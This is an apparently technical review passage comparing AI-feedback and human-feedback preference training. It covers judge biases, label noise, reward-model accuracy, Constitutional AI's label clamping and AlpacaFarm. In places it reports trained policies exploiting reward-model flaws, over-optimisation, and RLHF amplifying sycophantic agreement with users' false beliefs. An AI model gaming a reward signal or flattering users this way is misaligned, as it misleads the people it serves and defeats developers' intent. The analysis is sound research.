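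That can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened with two reward models that both learned from AI labels. PaLM 2 L labelled the summaries once with a short prompt that asked which was better, and once with detailed instructions and written reasoning:

| Judge's prompt | Judge's agreement with people | Reward model's accuracy | Policy's wins over baseline | Policy's head-to-head wins |
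|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no reasoning | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 41% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 59% |

The detailed prompt produced labels closer to people's, and people clearly preferred the resulting policy, though correcting for length narrows the head-to-head result to 55% against 45%. The reward model trained on those labels was nevertheless the less accurate of the two, so a developer who chose between the reward models by accuracy would have ended up with the policy people liked less.

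Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks two answers correctly, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. As Bai and colleagues found, a judge that reasons in writing gives probabilities near 0 or 1, and a reward model that fits such labels learns larger score differences. Lee and colleagues used the same KL penalty for both policies, so larger differences would have pushed the policy further from its starting point. The detailed prompt may therefore have won partly because its rewards led to stronger training. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, and with only two policies, chance differences between training runs could also have contributed.

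Later research supports the point that accuracy is an incomplete guide. *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, cites *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) for the finding that the variance of the scores a reward model gives a policy's answers also affects training. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still train the policy slowly if its scores were almost identical. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did, though other reward models, not people, judged the results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward-model accuracy with the quality of the resulting policy in synthetic experiments and concluded that accuracy alone can be an inadequate predictor.

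A reward model's accuracy is more useful when the model only has to choose among finished answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its benchmark strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers from a fixed model. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. That doesn't help explain Google's results, because every reward model and policy there came from PaLM 2 XS.

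### Judge size and the order of the answers

Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of judge on summaries. The smaller ones agreed with people less and showed more position bias:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Same position in both orders | Position it favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | First (94% of them) |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

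Much of the smallest judge's weakness seems to come from position bias. On 56% of pairs, it chose a different summary when the order was swapped. If its final verdicts on those pairs were no better than chance, half of them, or 28% of all pairs, would match the human choice. To reach 62.7% agreement overall, it must then have matched people on about 79% of the remaining pairs. The same calculation gives about 84% for the largest judge. The gap between the two judges is therefore only about 5 points on pairs where each chose the same summary in both orders, compared with about 15 points overall.

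Averaging over the two orders turns many of the contradictory verdicts into weak labels. For example, if the small judge gives summary A a probability of 0.1 when A comes first and 0.8 when A comes second, the average is 0.45. A reward model trained on that soft label is trained to score the two summaries about equally, whereas rounding it to a hard label would record a definite preference for B. Swapping the order therefore works best with soft labels. It also doubles the number of judgments needed, and it doesn't correct biases that apply in both positions, such as a bias toward longer answers.

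This may be why the small judge was still useful for training. When PaLM 2 XS supplied the labels instead of PaLM 2 L, agreement with human preferences fell by 15 points and the reward model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 66.4%. But people still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the larger judge's policy. That difference is just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

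The judge model's size affected agreement more than its prompt did. Across the three tasks, the best prompts raised agreement by 1.3 to 2.7 points over the short prompt. On summaries, having the judge write out its reasoning helped, but giving it examples did not. Eight examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%, perhaps because the judge already understood the task and the examples distracted it. On harmlessness, two examples helped. The judge's best agreement was 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness, well below the 78% that people usually quote from this study.

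### Scoring answers without a reward model

To avoid relying on a reward model that goes stale as the policy changes, Lee and colleagues also had the judge score each new answer during training. The judge reads a single answer and assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10. The answer's score is the average of the ten numbers, weighted by those probabilities:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x).$$

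If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the score is 7.1. The method then rescales the score to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

Calling a large judge for every answer takes a lot of compute, so Google used PaLM 2 XS. On summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 74% of the time. They preferred it 60% of the time to a policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's labels, or 56% after correcting for length. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, yet people preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time, so the model could evidently recognise better answers than it usually wrote.

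*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that an AI judge's scores agree with human preferences more often than its pairwise choices do, which is another reason to use scores.

The 60% result doesn't prove that staleness was the problem, because direct scoring also removes the errors a reward model makes when it imitates the judge and replaces comparisons with scores. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the reward model's effect in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. They again used PaLM 2 XS as the policy and PaLM 2 L as the judge. At each step, the policy wrote two new answers, the judge chose between them, and DPO updated the policy. They call this online DPO to distinguish it from the usual offline version, which learns from labels collected in advance.

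They then ran online DPO again, replacing the judge with the fixed reward model from their RLAIF training. The resulting policy was better than the one from RLAIF, but it won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained directly on the judge's feedback. Since the training method was the same, the gap must come from the reward model. It is still unclear how much of the gap was due to the reward model's staleness and how much to its imperfect imitation of the judge. An AI model, Gemini Pro, picked the winners in this test.

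Judge size made a large difference when the judge labelled the policy's new answers. In Gemini Pro's comparisons, online DPO beat a policy trained with RLHF 50% of the time with PaLM 2 XS as the judge, 64% with PaLM 2 S and 87% with PaLM 2 L. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, replacing the smallest judge with the largest raised the win rate over the baseline by only about 3 points. Using a fixed reward model may have lost much of the benefit of the better judge.

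### How much the tie proves

The overview *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites the lack of a statistically significant preference as evidence that AI and human feedback perform comparably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that AI feedback "can match" human feedback on tasks like summarization and dialogue. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more cautiously calls AI feedback "competitive in some settings".

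A test that finds no significant difference may have had too few ratings to detect one. To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would ignore and show that the true difference is probably smaller. Lee and colleagues didn't do this, but their figures allow a rough check. A gap between 68% and 71% has a p-value of 0.07 if each percentage comes from about 1,500 ratings, though because the percentages are rounded, the number could be anywhere from about 900 to 3,500. With 1,500 independent ratings, a head-to-head result of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the three people who rated each prompt always agreed, there would in effect be only 500 ratings, and the margin would be about 4.4 points.

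The objection is therefore correct, but it doesn't weaken the result much. The ratings make it unlikely that people preferred one policy 60% of the time, though a 53% preference is still possible and might matter to a company with millions of users.

These margins only account for the choice of raters and prompts. Training the same model again can also give a better or worse policy, and the main comparison seems to include only one policy per method for each task. AI feedback with the detailed prompt beat the baseline 67% of the time in the experiment with two prompts and 71% of the time in the main comparison, apparently with the same reward model. This four-point difference is twice the gap between AI and human feedback.

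#### The human side of the comparison

An AI judge also helped select the policy trained on human labels. For every policy, Lee and colleagues took four high-reward versions from different points in training. They used a language model to estimate how often each version beat the baseline, read roughly a dozen answers themselves, and picked the version that did best on both counts. This could have removed versions that had learned to exploit flaws in the human-trained reward model. It's hard to tell which method gained more from this selection, but a developer using only human feedback would have had to choose a version without the AI judge.

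The human labels were also older than the models they trained. OpenAI and Anthropic had collected them for answers from their own models, not from PaLM 2 XS. Lambert notes that human labels work best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. The AI labels had the same disadvantage because they covered the same pairs, so the comparison was fair to both. But a company can learn little from it about how AI labels would compare with new human labels for its own model's answers.

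#### The judge and the tasks

Lee and colleagues describe their judge's 78% agreement as good in absolute terms because Stiennon and colleagues had estimated that human labellers agree with each other 73–77% of the time on this dataset. The two figures cover different pairs, because Lee and colleagues calculated the 78% using only pairs that the annotator had rated with high confidence (1, 2, 8 or 9 on the confidence scale). People would probably agree with each other more often on those pairs too. Even on the same pairs, the comparison would be doubtful, since a judge can agree with individual people more often than those people agree with each other.

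The three tasks are also ones where preference training worked. The researchers tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but after they corrected for length, neither human nor AI feedback improved much on the baseline. They left it out of the main comparison, which is reasonable because a tie between two methods that both failed would show very little.

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and current judges and policies are both far more capable. Better judges should make AI labels more reliable, but better policies write answers that are harder to tell apart. For this reason, Guo and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to larger policies. The 2023 tie doesn't show which effect is stronger.

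### Later comparisons

The study by Guo and colleagues seems to be the only later one in which people compared RLHF and RLAIF policies on the same Reddit task. Raters saw summaries from four policies and picked the best:

| Policy | Labels it learned from | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | AI labels for its own new summaries | 58% |
| Offline DPO | Older human labels | 7% |
| RLHF | Older human labels, through a reward model | 6% |
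| RLAIF | AI labels, through a reward model | 3% |
| Tie | | 26% |

In the four-way comparison, RLHF got twice as many votes as RLAIF, but both got very few, and the sample was probably small. In a separate comparison of online and offline DPO, the reported 63.74% wins, 28.57% ties and 7.69% losses match counts of 58, 26 and 7 out of 91. If the four-way comparison was about as large, the gap between RLHF and RLAIF came from around three summaries. Gemini Pro's judgments slightly favored RLAIF, since online DPO beat the RLHF policy 87% of the time and the RLAIF policy 82% of the time. Neither result is a good reason to doubt the tie that Lee and colleagues found.

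The 58% for online DPO is more informative. Its policy also started from PaLM 2 XS, and raters gave its summaries an average of 3.95 out of 5 for quality, against 3.38 for RLHF. Its summaries were longer, but they also scored higher than the other methods' summaries of similar length. So the small model could have improved much further than RLHF or RLAIF took it. Both methods used a reward model trained only once, on other models' answers, and this shared weakness may have hidden a difference in label quality.

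Two other results from Lee and colleagues fit this explanation. As described above, using a much worse judge made little difference to the policy. Adding AI labels to the human ones also didn't help. With a reward model trained on both, the policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant.

On the dialogue tasks, people also preferred online DPO with AI labels to offline DPO with human labels, by 59% to 20% on helpfulness and 60% to 4% on harmlessness, with the rest ties. The AI labels were for the policy's current answers and the human labels were for old ones, so this isn't evidence that AI labels are better than human ones. A fair test would need people to label new answers throughout training, which Guo and colleagues considered too expensive.

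Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, returned to the same summaries and dialogue data with newer models. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on either human labels or labels from GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not people, then compared the results with a supervised baseline on 4,000 test prompts for each dataset:

| Labels used for training | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
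| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| Human, original | 59.4% | 51.0% |
| Human, after flipping | 60.2% | 55.7% |

Their main results use the last row, where human labels lead by 6.5 points on dialogue. But Xu and colleagues had changed those labels to remove annotators' mistakes. They trained a reward model on the original human choices and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 20% of the summary labels and 25% of the dialogue labels. The resulting policies were better, which suggests that this worked. With the original labels, the lead shrinks to 1.8 points on dialogue and 0.2 on summaries.

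On summaries, the policies trained on GPT-4o labels and on the original human labels again nearly tied, and both clearly improved. On dialogue, they also performed about equally, but neither was distinguishable from the baseline, since each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

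## What four kinds of label error do to the learned reward

Switching to a much worse judge did little harm to Google's policy, perhaps because some label errors do far less damage than others. We can calculate the differences by hand if we assume that the reward model has unlimited labels, the policy reaches its exact optimum, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward model reproduces the labeller's probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note this for human labels. With soft labels from an AI judge, the model converges to the judge's probability $\tilde g$ instead of people's $g$. The learned reward difference between two answers is then the log-odds of $\tilde g$, and its error is

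$$e=\log\frac{\tilde g}{1-\tilde g}-\log\frac{g}{1-g}.$$

In the optimal policy, this error multiplies the odds of writing the first answer rather than the second by $\exp(e/\beta)$.

This factor can be large even when $g$ and $\tilde g$ look close. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a preference probability rising from 0.50 to 0.53. This changes the reward difference by 0.12 and, at $\beta=0.1$, raises the policy's odds by a factor of 3.3. The same three-point rise near certainty, from 0.96 to 0.99, changes the reward difference by 1.42, almost twelve times as much.

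The table applies the formula to four invented judges. Each has the one fault named in the first column and otherwise reports people's own probability. The last column uses $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that is equally likely to write either answer.

| The judge's fault | People's probability | Judge's label | Reward difference | Policy's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 20% of its labels at random | 60% | 56% | 0.24 instead of 0.41 | 11 to 1 instead of 58 to 1 |
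| Adds 0.5 to the log-odds per extra 100 words | 50% | 62% | 0.50 instead of 0 | 148 to 1 instead of even |
| Is overconfident | 70% | 90% | 2.20 instead of 0.85 | 3.5 billion to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1 |
| Adds 1 to the log-odds of the answer it reads first, in random order | 60% | 58% | 0.32 instead of 0.41 | 25 to 1 instead of 58 to 1 |

### Random noise

If a judge flips a share $\varepsilon$ of its labels regardless of what the answers contain, its probability becomes

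$$\tilde g=(1-\varepsilon)\,g+\varepsilon\,(1-g).$$

If the judge flips 20% of its labels ($\varepsilon=0.2$), a 60% human preference becomes $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56$. Every preference moves toward 50%, but none crosses it as long as the judge flips fewer than half of its labels, so the better answer still gets the higher reward. Strong preferences shrink the most. A 90% preference becomes 74%, which roughly halves the reward difference, and even a unanimous preference becomes only 80%.

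The shrinkage makes no difference if the developer only wants to pick the best of several finished answers. That requires only the right order of the rewards, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, smaller reward differences keep the policy closer to its starting point, much as a larger $\beta$ would. Lowering $\beta$ partly compensates, but no single value restores every difference because they shrink by unequal amounts.

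A developer who knows the flip rate can remove its effect. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write $L(y_w,y_l)$ for the usual loss on a label and $L(y_l,y_w)$ for the loss on the same label reversed, and train on

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the clean labels. An older remedy, conservative DPO, treats each label as having probability $1-\varepsilon$ of being right. That keeps the model's predicted probabilities from reaching 0 or 1, but with unlimited data it applies the noise a second time, and the 56% in the example drops to 53.6%.

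The corrected loss is unbiased but needs more labels as the flip rate rises. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that the number required grows by roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. They tested the loss by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct preferences for 10,000 training pairs, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Conservative DPO reached 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the score was 0.78 on noisy labels and 0.94 with the correction. Noise therefore does some harm when data is limited. The correction also requires a known flip rate, which is harder to obtain when the errors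 come from a judge than when researchers flip the labels themselves.

Real judges also make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate depend on the pair. Unequal noise can change the ranking. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to C, and 65% prefer B to C. If the judge flips 30% of its labels on A against C and none on B against C, its labels will favour A over C only 58% of the time, but B over C still 65% of the time. A reward model that never sees A compared with B will then rank B above A, even though the judge's labels favour the answer most people prefer in both pairs.

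### Bias toward a feature of the answer

Suppose the judge adds 0.005 to an answer's log-odds for every word. Write $b(y)$ for this bonus and $r$ for the reward that matches people's preferences. The judge's log-odds are then

$$\log\frac{\tilde g}{1-\tilde g}=\big[r(x,y_1)+b(y_1)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+b(y_2)\big].$$

The right-hand side is a difference between two rewards, so $r+b$ fits the judge's labels perfectly. If the comparisons connect all the answers to a prompt, $r+b$ is also the only reward that fits, apart from an added constant. The reward model therefore learns the entire bonus.

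When two answers are equally good, the one with 100 extra words gets 62% of the labels. Training then multiplies the policy's odds of writing the longer answer by $e^5$, or about 148. With 200 extra words, the factor is over 22,000. A worse answer with 100 extra words also gets the higher reward unless more than 62% of people prefer the shorter one.

How visible this is depends on how often the reference policy writes the longer answer. If it does so half the time, the trained policy does so 99.3% of the time, but if it does so once in a thousand times, the trained policy does so only 13% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this dependence for any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't.

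*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) trained a model on preference labels with a bias of known size. It added a signature to every answer in a preference dataset and simulated 60 annotators, who on average favoured women's names and names common among Black Americans. The average bias was about 1.0 in log-odds, enough for an answer with a favoured name to win 73% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. Before training, a small Qwen model signed with a woman's name half the time. After DPO, the probability was 0.96, or odds of about 27 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 in the labels.

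Adding more labellers helps only if their biases differ. In the same experiment, one group of 20 annotators had the opposite bias on the racial coding of the names. The pooled votes preferred the favoured names by 0.70 in log-odds, less than the annotators' average bias of 1.13, but the policy still ended up signing with those names 99% of the time. AI judges that tend to make the same mistakes, as the best ones did in the seven-language test, would cancel even less of each other's bias.

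No statistical method can remove a shared bias using the labels alone. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes look exactly the same whether a feature makes an answer better or every annotator is biased toward it to the same degree. Their method removed 81% to 95% of the planted shift, but the developer first has to name the feature and decide how often the policy should show it. They suggest that a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased could determine that rate.

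#### When the bias varies from pair to pair

A judge may favour a feature strongly in some pairs and dislike it in others. Shapira and colleagues studied this for labellers' preference for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They show that under light optimisation, training makes agreement more common only if the log-odds of labellers preferring the agreeing answer are positive on average. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. The average log-odds are $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60$, or about −0.09, so training makes agreement slightly less common even though agreeing answers win most comparisons.

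To test the prediction, the researchers had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the kept answer agreed more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average, and less often on the others.

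### Overconfidence

A judge that assigns a 90% probability to a preference that 70% of people share multiplies the log-odds by 2.6. If it does this on every pair, the learned reward is 2.6 times the reward that people's labels would give. The ranking of responses stays the same. Because the optimal policy depends only on the reward divided by $\beta$, training produces the policy that accurate labels would give with $\beta$ divided by 2.6. A developer who intended a $\beta$ of 0.1 has in effect trained with 0.038, and could undo the error by raising $\beta$ to 0.26.

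If the judge is overconfident only on some prompts, the policy moves too far on those prompts, but the ranking of answers to each prompt stays the same. The ranking can change when the judge is more overconfident about some answers to a prompt than others. Suppose 75% of people prefer A to C, and 70% prefer B to C. The judge estimates the first figure correctly but puts the second at 90%, perhaps because it gives too much weight to a fact on which B and C differ. The reward model then scores A 1.10 above C and B 2.20 above C. People's preferences imply that 56% would choose A over B, while the learned rewards imply that 75% would choose B. The judge agreed with the majority on both pairs, so an agreement rate would show no error.

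### The order of the answers

A judge's bias toward the answer it reads first affects the learned reward differently from a bias toward length, because the reward model scores each answer alone and can't reward position directly. The effect depends on how the developer ordered the answers. If a newer model's answers always came first, the reward model could learn to give higher scores to whatever is typical of that model's answers.

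Randomizing the order of the answers prevents this. Suppose being first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds. If 60% of people prefer an answer, the judge picks it 80% of the time when it comes first and 36% when it comes second. The average is 58%, the same as if the judge had no position preference but flipped about 10% of its labels on this pair. Two equally good answers average exactly 50%. Randomizing therefore turns the position preference into noise, which weakens the learned reward without biasing it in any direction.

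Running the judge in both orders and averaging the probabilities gives the same 58%, without the extra randomness of a single shuffled verdict. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the full 60%, if position adds a fixed amount to them.

### What rounding does

The calculations so far use soft labels. Rounding them turns the 56%, 62% and 90% in the table into certain wins. For the judge that favours length, the longer of two equally good answers then wins every time instead of 62% of the time.

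Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a hard label pushes the two scores apart without limit, so the best policy never writes the losing answer, whatever the value of $\beta$. Human labels can cause the same problem when there are few of them. If 80% of people prefer an answer and three people vote, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it, which makes the preference look certain. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) notes that each pair usually has only one or a few labels, while the policy may have billions of parameters to fit them.

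A separate reward model gives some protection against label errors. It can't fit every pair separately, so it partly averages the labels of similar pairs, and developers usually regularise it to keep its scores moderate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps ordinary RLHF close to the reference policy, and that DPO loses this effect by skipping the reward model.

Collecting enough votes to measure each preference would be very expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the confidence required. They instead keep only pairs whose responses an initial reward model scores far apart, because a single hard label loses less information on those pairs.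 Using an AI judge's token probabilities also avoids the expense, but they reflect the judge's preferences rather than people's.

Soft labels can still lead to worse answers than hard labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes a toy problem with 100 possible answers, in which the training data contained many poor ones. A model that fitted the soft labels exactly still favoured a poor answer, while one trained on hard labels moved to better ones. The soft labels were correct, but they gave moderate rewards, which kept the model close to its training data. The paper's method uses soft labels to give clear preferences more weight than near-ties, and it produced better answers than hard labels in tests with AI feedback.

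### Two judges with the same agreement rate

Suppose that in every pair, people clearly prefer one answer, and one answer is 100 words longer than the other. The preferred answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. The noisy judge picks the preferred answer 80% of the time regardless of length. The biased judge picks it 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter, so it also agrees with people on 80% of pairs.

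Suppose the reward model can detect only which answer is better and which is longer. It gives the better answer a bonus $q$ and the longer one a bonus $\ell$. From the biased judge's labels, it learns

$$q+\ell=\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}=2.20,\qquad q-\ell=\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}=0.85,$$

which gives $q=1.52$ and $\ell=0.67$. From the noisy judge's labels, it learns $q=1.39$ and $\ell=0$.

With the noisy judge, the optimal policy does not shift toward longer answers. With the biased judge, at $\beta=0.1$, it multiplies the odds of the longer of two equally good answers by about 850. If the length bonus keeps growing at the same rate, a worse answer outranks a better one once it is about 230 words longer. No labelled pair differs in length by that much, so testing the reward model on similar pairs would not reveal the problem, but the policy can still write such answers.

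A developer who chose between these judges by agreement rate might pick the worse one. If the biased judge improved from 90% to 94% on pairs where the better answer is longer, its agreement with people would rise to 82%, higher than the noisy judge's. Its length bonus would also rise, from 0.67 to 0.95. The developer could detect the bias by comparing the judge's error rates, which would be 6% when the better answer is longer and 30% when it is shorter.

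### When the assumptions fail

People's preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and even if they do, noisy labels may not. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. Under Bradley–Terry, 98.8% must then prefer A to C. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the reward differences that match the labels are 1.05 for each of the first two pairs and 1.34 for the third. But the first two differences add up to about 2.1, so no set of rewards can match all three, and the reward model has to compromise. If the three pairs are equally common in the training data, it still ranks the answers correctly.

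Shapira and colleagues bound how much such a misfit can hide a bias. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the average gap between the labellers' probabilities and the reward model's, on pairs where only one answer has the favoured feature. If all those probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the learned reward must favour the feature on average whenever the labellers' average log-odds in its favour exceed $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average gap of 3 percentage points, the threshold is 0.33, so average log-odds of 0.5 would guarantee that the learned reward favours the feature. With a gap of 5 points, the threshold is 0.56, so the same log-odds would not guarantee it.

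Limited data causes a separate problem when some answers are never compared. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a case with three possible answers and comparisons between only two of them. The training loss (of IPO, a relative of DPO) fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two answers but does not constrain the probability of the third. A policy can therefore fit the labels perfectly and still often write the third answer, which the reference policy never would. Even a perfect judge would not prevent this, because the third answer is never shown to it.

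Under strong optimisation, where the KL penalty is weak, the policy depends more on the few highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can then make agreement more common, even when correcting answers score higher on average.

Real training runs also stop well before the exact optimum. Ferrara and colleagues found that real annotators favored longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting by nearly the same margin, 0.99 and 0.98 in log-odds. Training the small Qwen model on those votes made its answers 96 tokens longer, but the increase in its use of Markdown was too small to distinguish from chance. The formula would have predicted similar shifts for both, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

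## Labels that are too certain: Constitutional AI and AlpacaFarm

Overconfident labels push the optimal policy further from its starting point, much as a smaller $\beta$ would. Two early projects deliberately made their judges' labels less certain. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* did so because very confident labels led to extreme answers. AlpacaFarm, Stanford's simulator of human feedback, did so because a judge that nearly always repeats its verdict is a poor model of a crowd.

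### Clamping the labels in Constitutional AI

For Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people supplied the helpfulness labels and a language model supplied the harmlessness labels. In the first version, a pre-trained model with no training as an assistant labeled each comparison without reasoning first. Its token probabilities were fairly well calibrated on test comparisons the researchers had written, and using them as soft labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

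In the second version, the model reasoned in writing before it chose. The researchers switched to a model that they had already trained to be helpful with human feedback, because it reasoned better. Reasoning made large models more accurate on the test comparisons, but it also pushed nearly every probability close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues found that policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. They therefore clamped each probability $p$ to between 40% and 60%:

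$$p_{\text{clamped}}=\min\big(0.6,\ \max(0.4,\ p)\big).$$

A looser clamp, at 20% and 80%, improved the results slightly. The tighter clamp improved them further, and the researchers used it for their main results.

For a label of 0.99, the tight clamp cuts the reward difference implied by the label from 4.60 to 0.41. It doesn't recover which pairs were close. Nearly all the original labels were near 0 or 1, so nearly all the clamped labels are 0.4 or 0.6, whether the choice was obvious or difficult.

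The clamp applied only to the harmlessness labels, but a single reward model learned from both the harmlessness and helpfulness labels. As a result, the clamp probably kept the policy closer to its starting point on provocative prompts than on ordinary requests.

Even with the finished method, policies trained for too long scolded users too harshly or added the same reassuring phrases to most replies to provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." *Constitutional AI* doesn't say that unclamped labels caused these replies. The researchers also rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

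The evidence for clamping is thin. Bai and colleagues describe the improvement as qualitative and give no figures comparing policies trained with and without the clamp. Crowd workers found the policy trained on clamped labels made with reasoning slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the policy trained on labels made without reasoning. But the two sets of labels also came from different models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the clamp.

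### Simulated crowd workers in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to let researchers compare training methods without paying for human labels each time, so they simulated the labels. If the simulation worked, a method that did well on simulated labels would also do well on human ones.

AlpacaFarm fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with example answers, then had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled these pairs for about $3,000. The simulated labels came from 13 AI annotators, of which five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The annotators had different prompts and worked examples, and two had instructions to prefer long or short answers.

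For training, Dubois and colleagues also flipped 25% of the simulated labels. To do this, they replaced a random half of all the labels with coin tosses, which differ from the annotator's choice half of the time. They paid only for the other half, so 1,000 labels cost $6, compared with $300 for human ones.

Before any labels were flipped, the pool agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs. A fourth person agreed with that majority on 66%, and the best single GPT-4 prompt on 68%. (The paper's description of its method gives the 65% for a single GPT-4 prompt, but its detailed results give it for the pool.) Flipping 25% of the labels should lower the pool's agreement to about 57.5%.

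The researchers measured variability by comparing one label with the majority of three others from the same kind of labeller:

| Labeller | Differed from the majority |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| Pool, without flips | 26% |
| People | 35% |
| Pool, with flips | 43% |

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators vary 8 percentage points more than humans with the random label flips and 9 points less without them, although Dubois and colleagues describe the simulation as close to human variability.

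#### Ranking the training methods

The simulation ranked models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. But the ranking included models as far apart as GPT-4 and LLaMA without fine-tuning, which are easy to rank correctly. Among the six models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94.

Two of those six had learned only from example answers, with no preference labels, so only the other four test the simulated training labels: reinforcement learning, picking the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers, fine-tuning on such picks, and fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair. They finished in that order with both kinds of label. The order of four methods would match by chance one time in 24, so this is decent evidence, but weaker than a correlation of 0.98 suggests.

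The sizes of the differences matched less well. The simulated annotators put ChatGPT 15 points ahead of the policy trained by reinforcement learning on simulated labels. People put ChatGPT 2 points behind the policy trained on human labels.

Dubois and colleagues also needed different KL coefficients for the two kinds of label, 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, which they attribute to the scale of the rewards. Randomly flipping labels shrinks reward differences, which would call for a smaller coefficient, but flipping 25% of them seems unlikely to explain a tenfold change on its own.

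### Why the noisy labels led to over-optimisation

When reinforcement learning used the crowd workers' labels, people liked the answers more and more at first. Then the win rate fell while the learned reward kept rising, which is called over-optimisation. The noisy simulation reproduced this pattern, but the win rate didn't fall when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels.

The likely reason is that a reward model trained on 10,000 labels can't average out all their random errors. It scores some answers too high, and training pushes the model toward high-scoring answers, including those. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that a 25% flip rate multiplies the number of labels needed by about four, which makes the 10,000 noisy labels equivalent to roughly 2,500 clean ones. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, run at temperature zero, are much easier for a reward model to learn to predict.

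Dubois and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they repeated the test with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With the varied pool and no flips, the win rate did not decline as $n$ grew. With random flips it did, even when all the labels came from one GPT-4 prompt, and the decline was strongest when the pool and the flips were combined.

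However, the researchers chose the flip rate to produce this match with human labels. They tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and used the lowest rate that caused over-optimisation. The experiment therefore shows that random errors can cause the decline seen with human labels, but it doesn't establish that they did.

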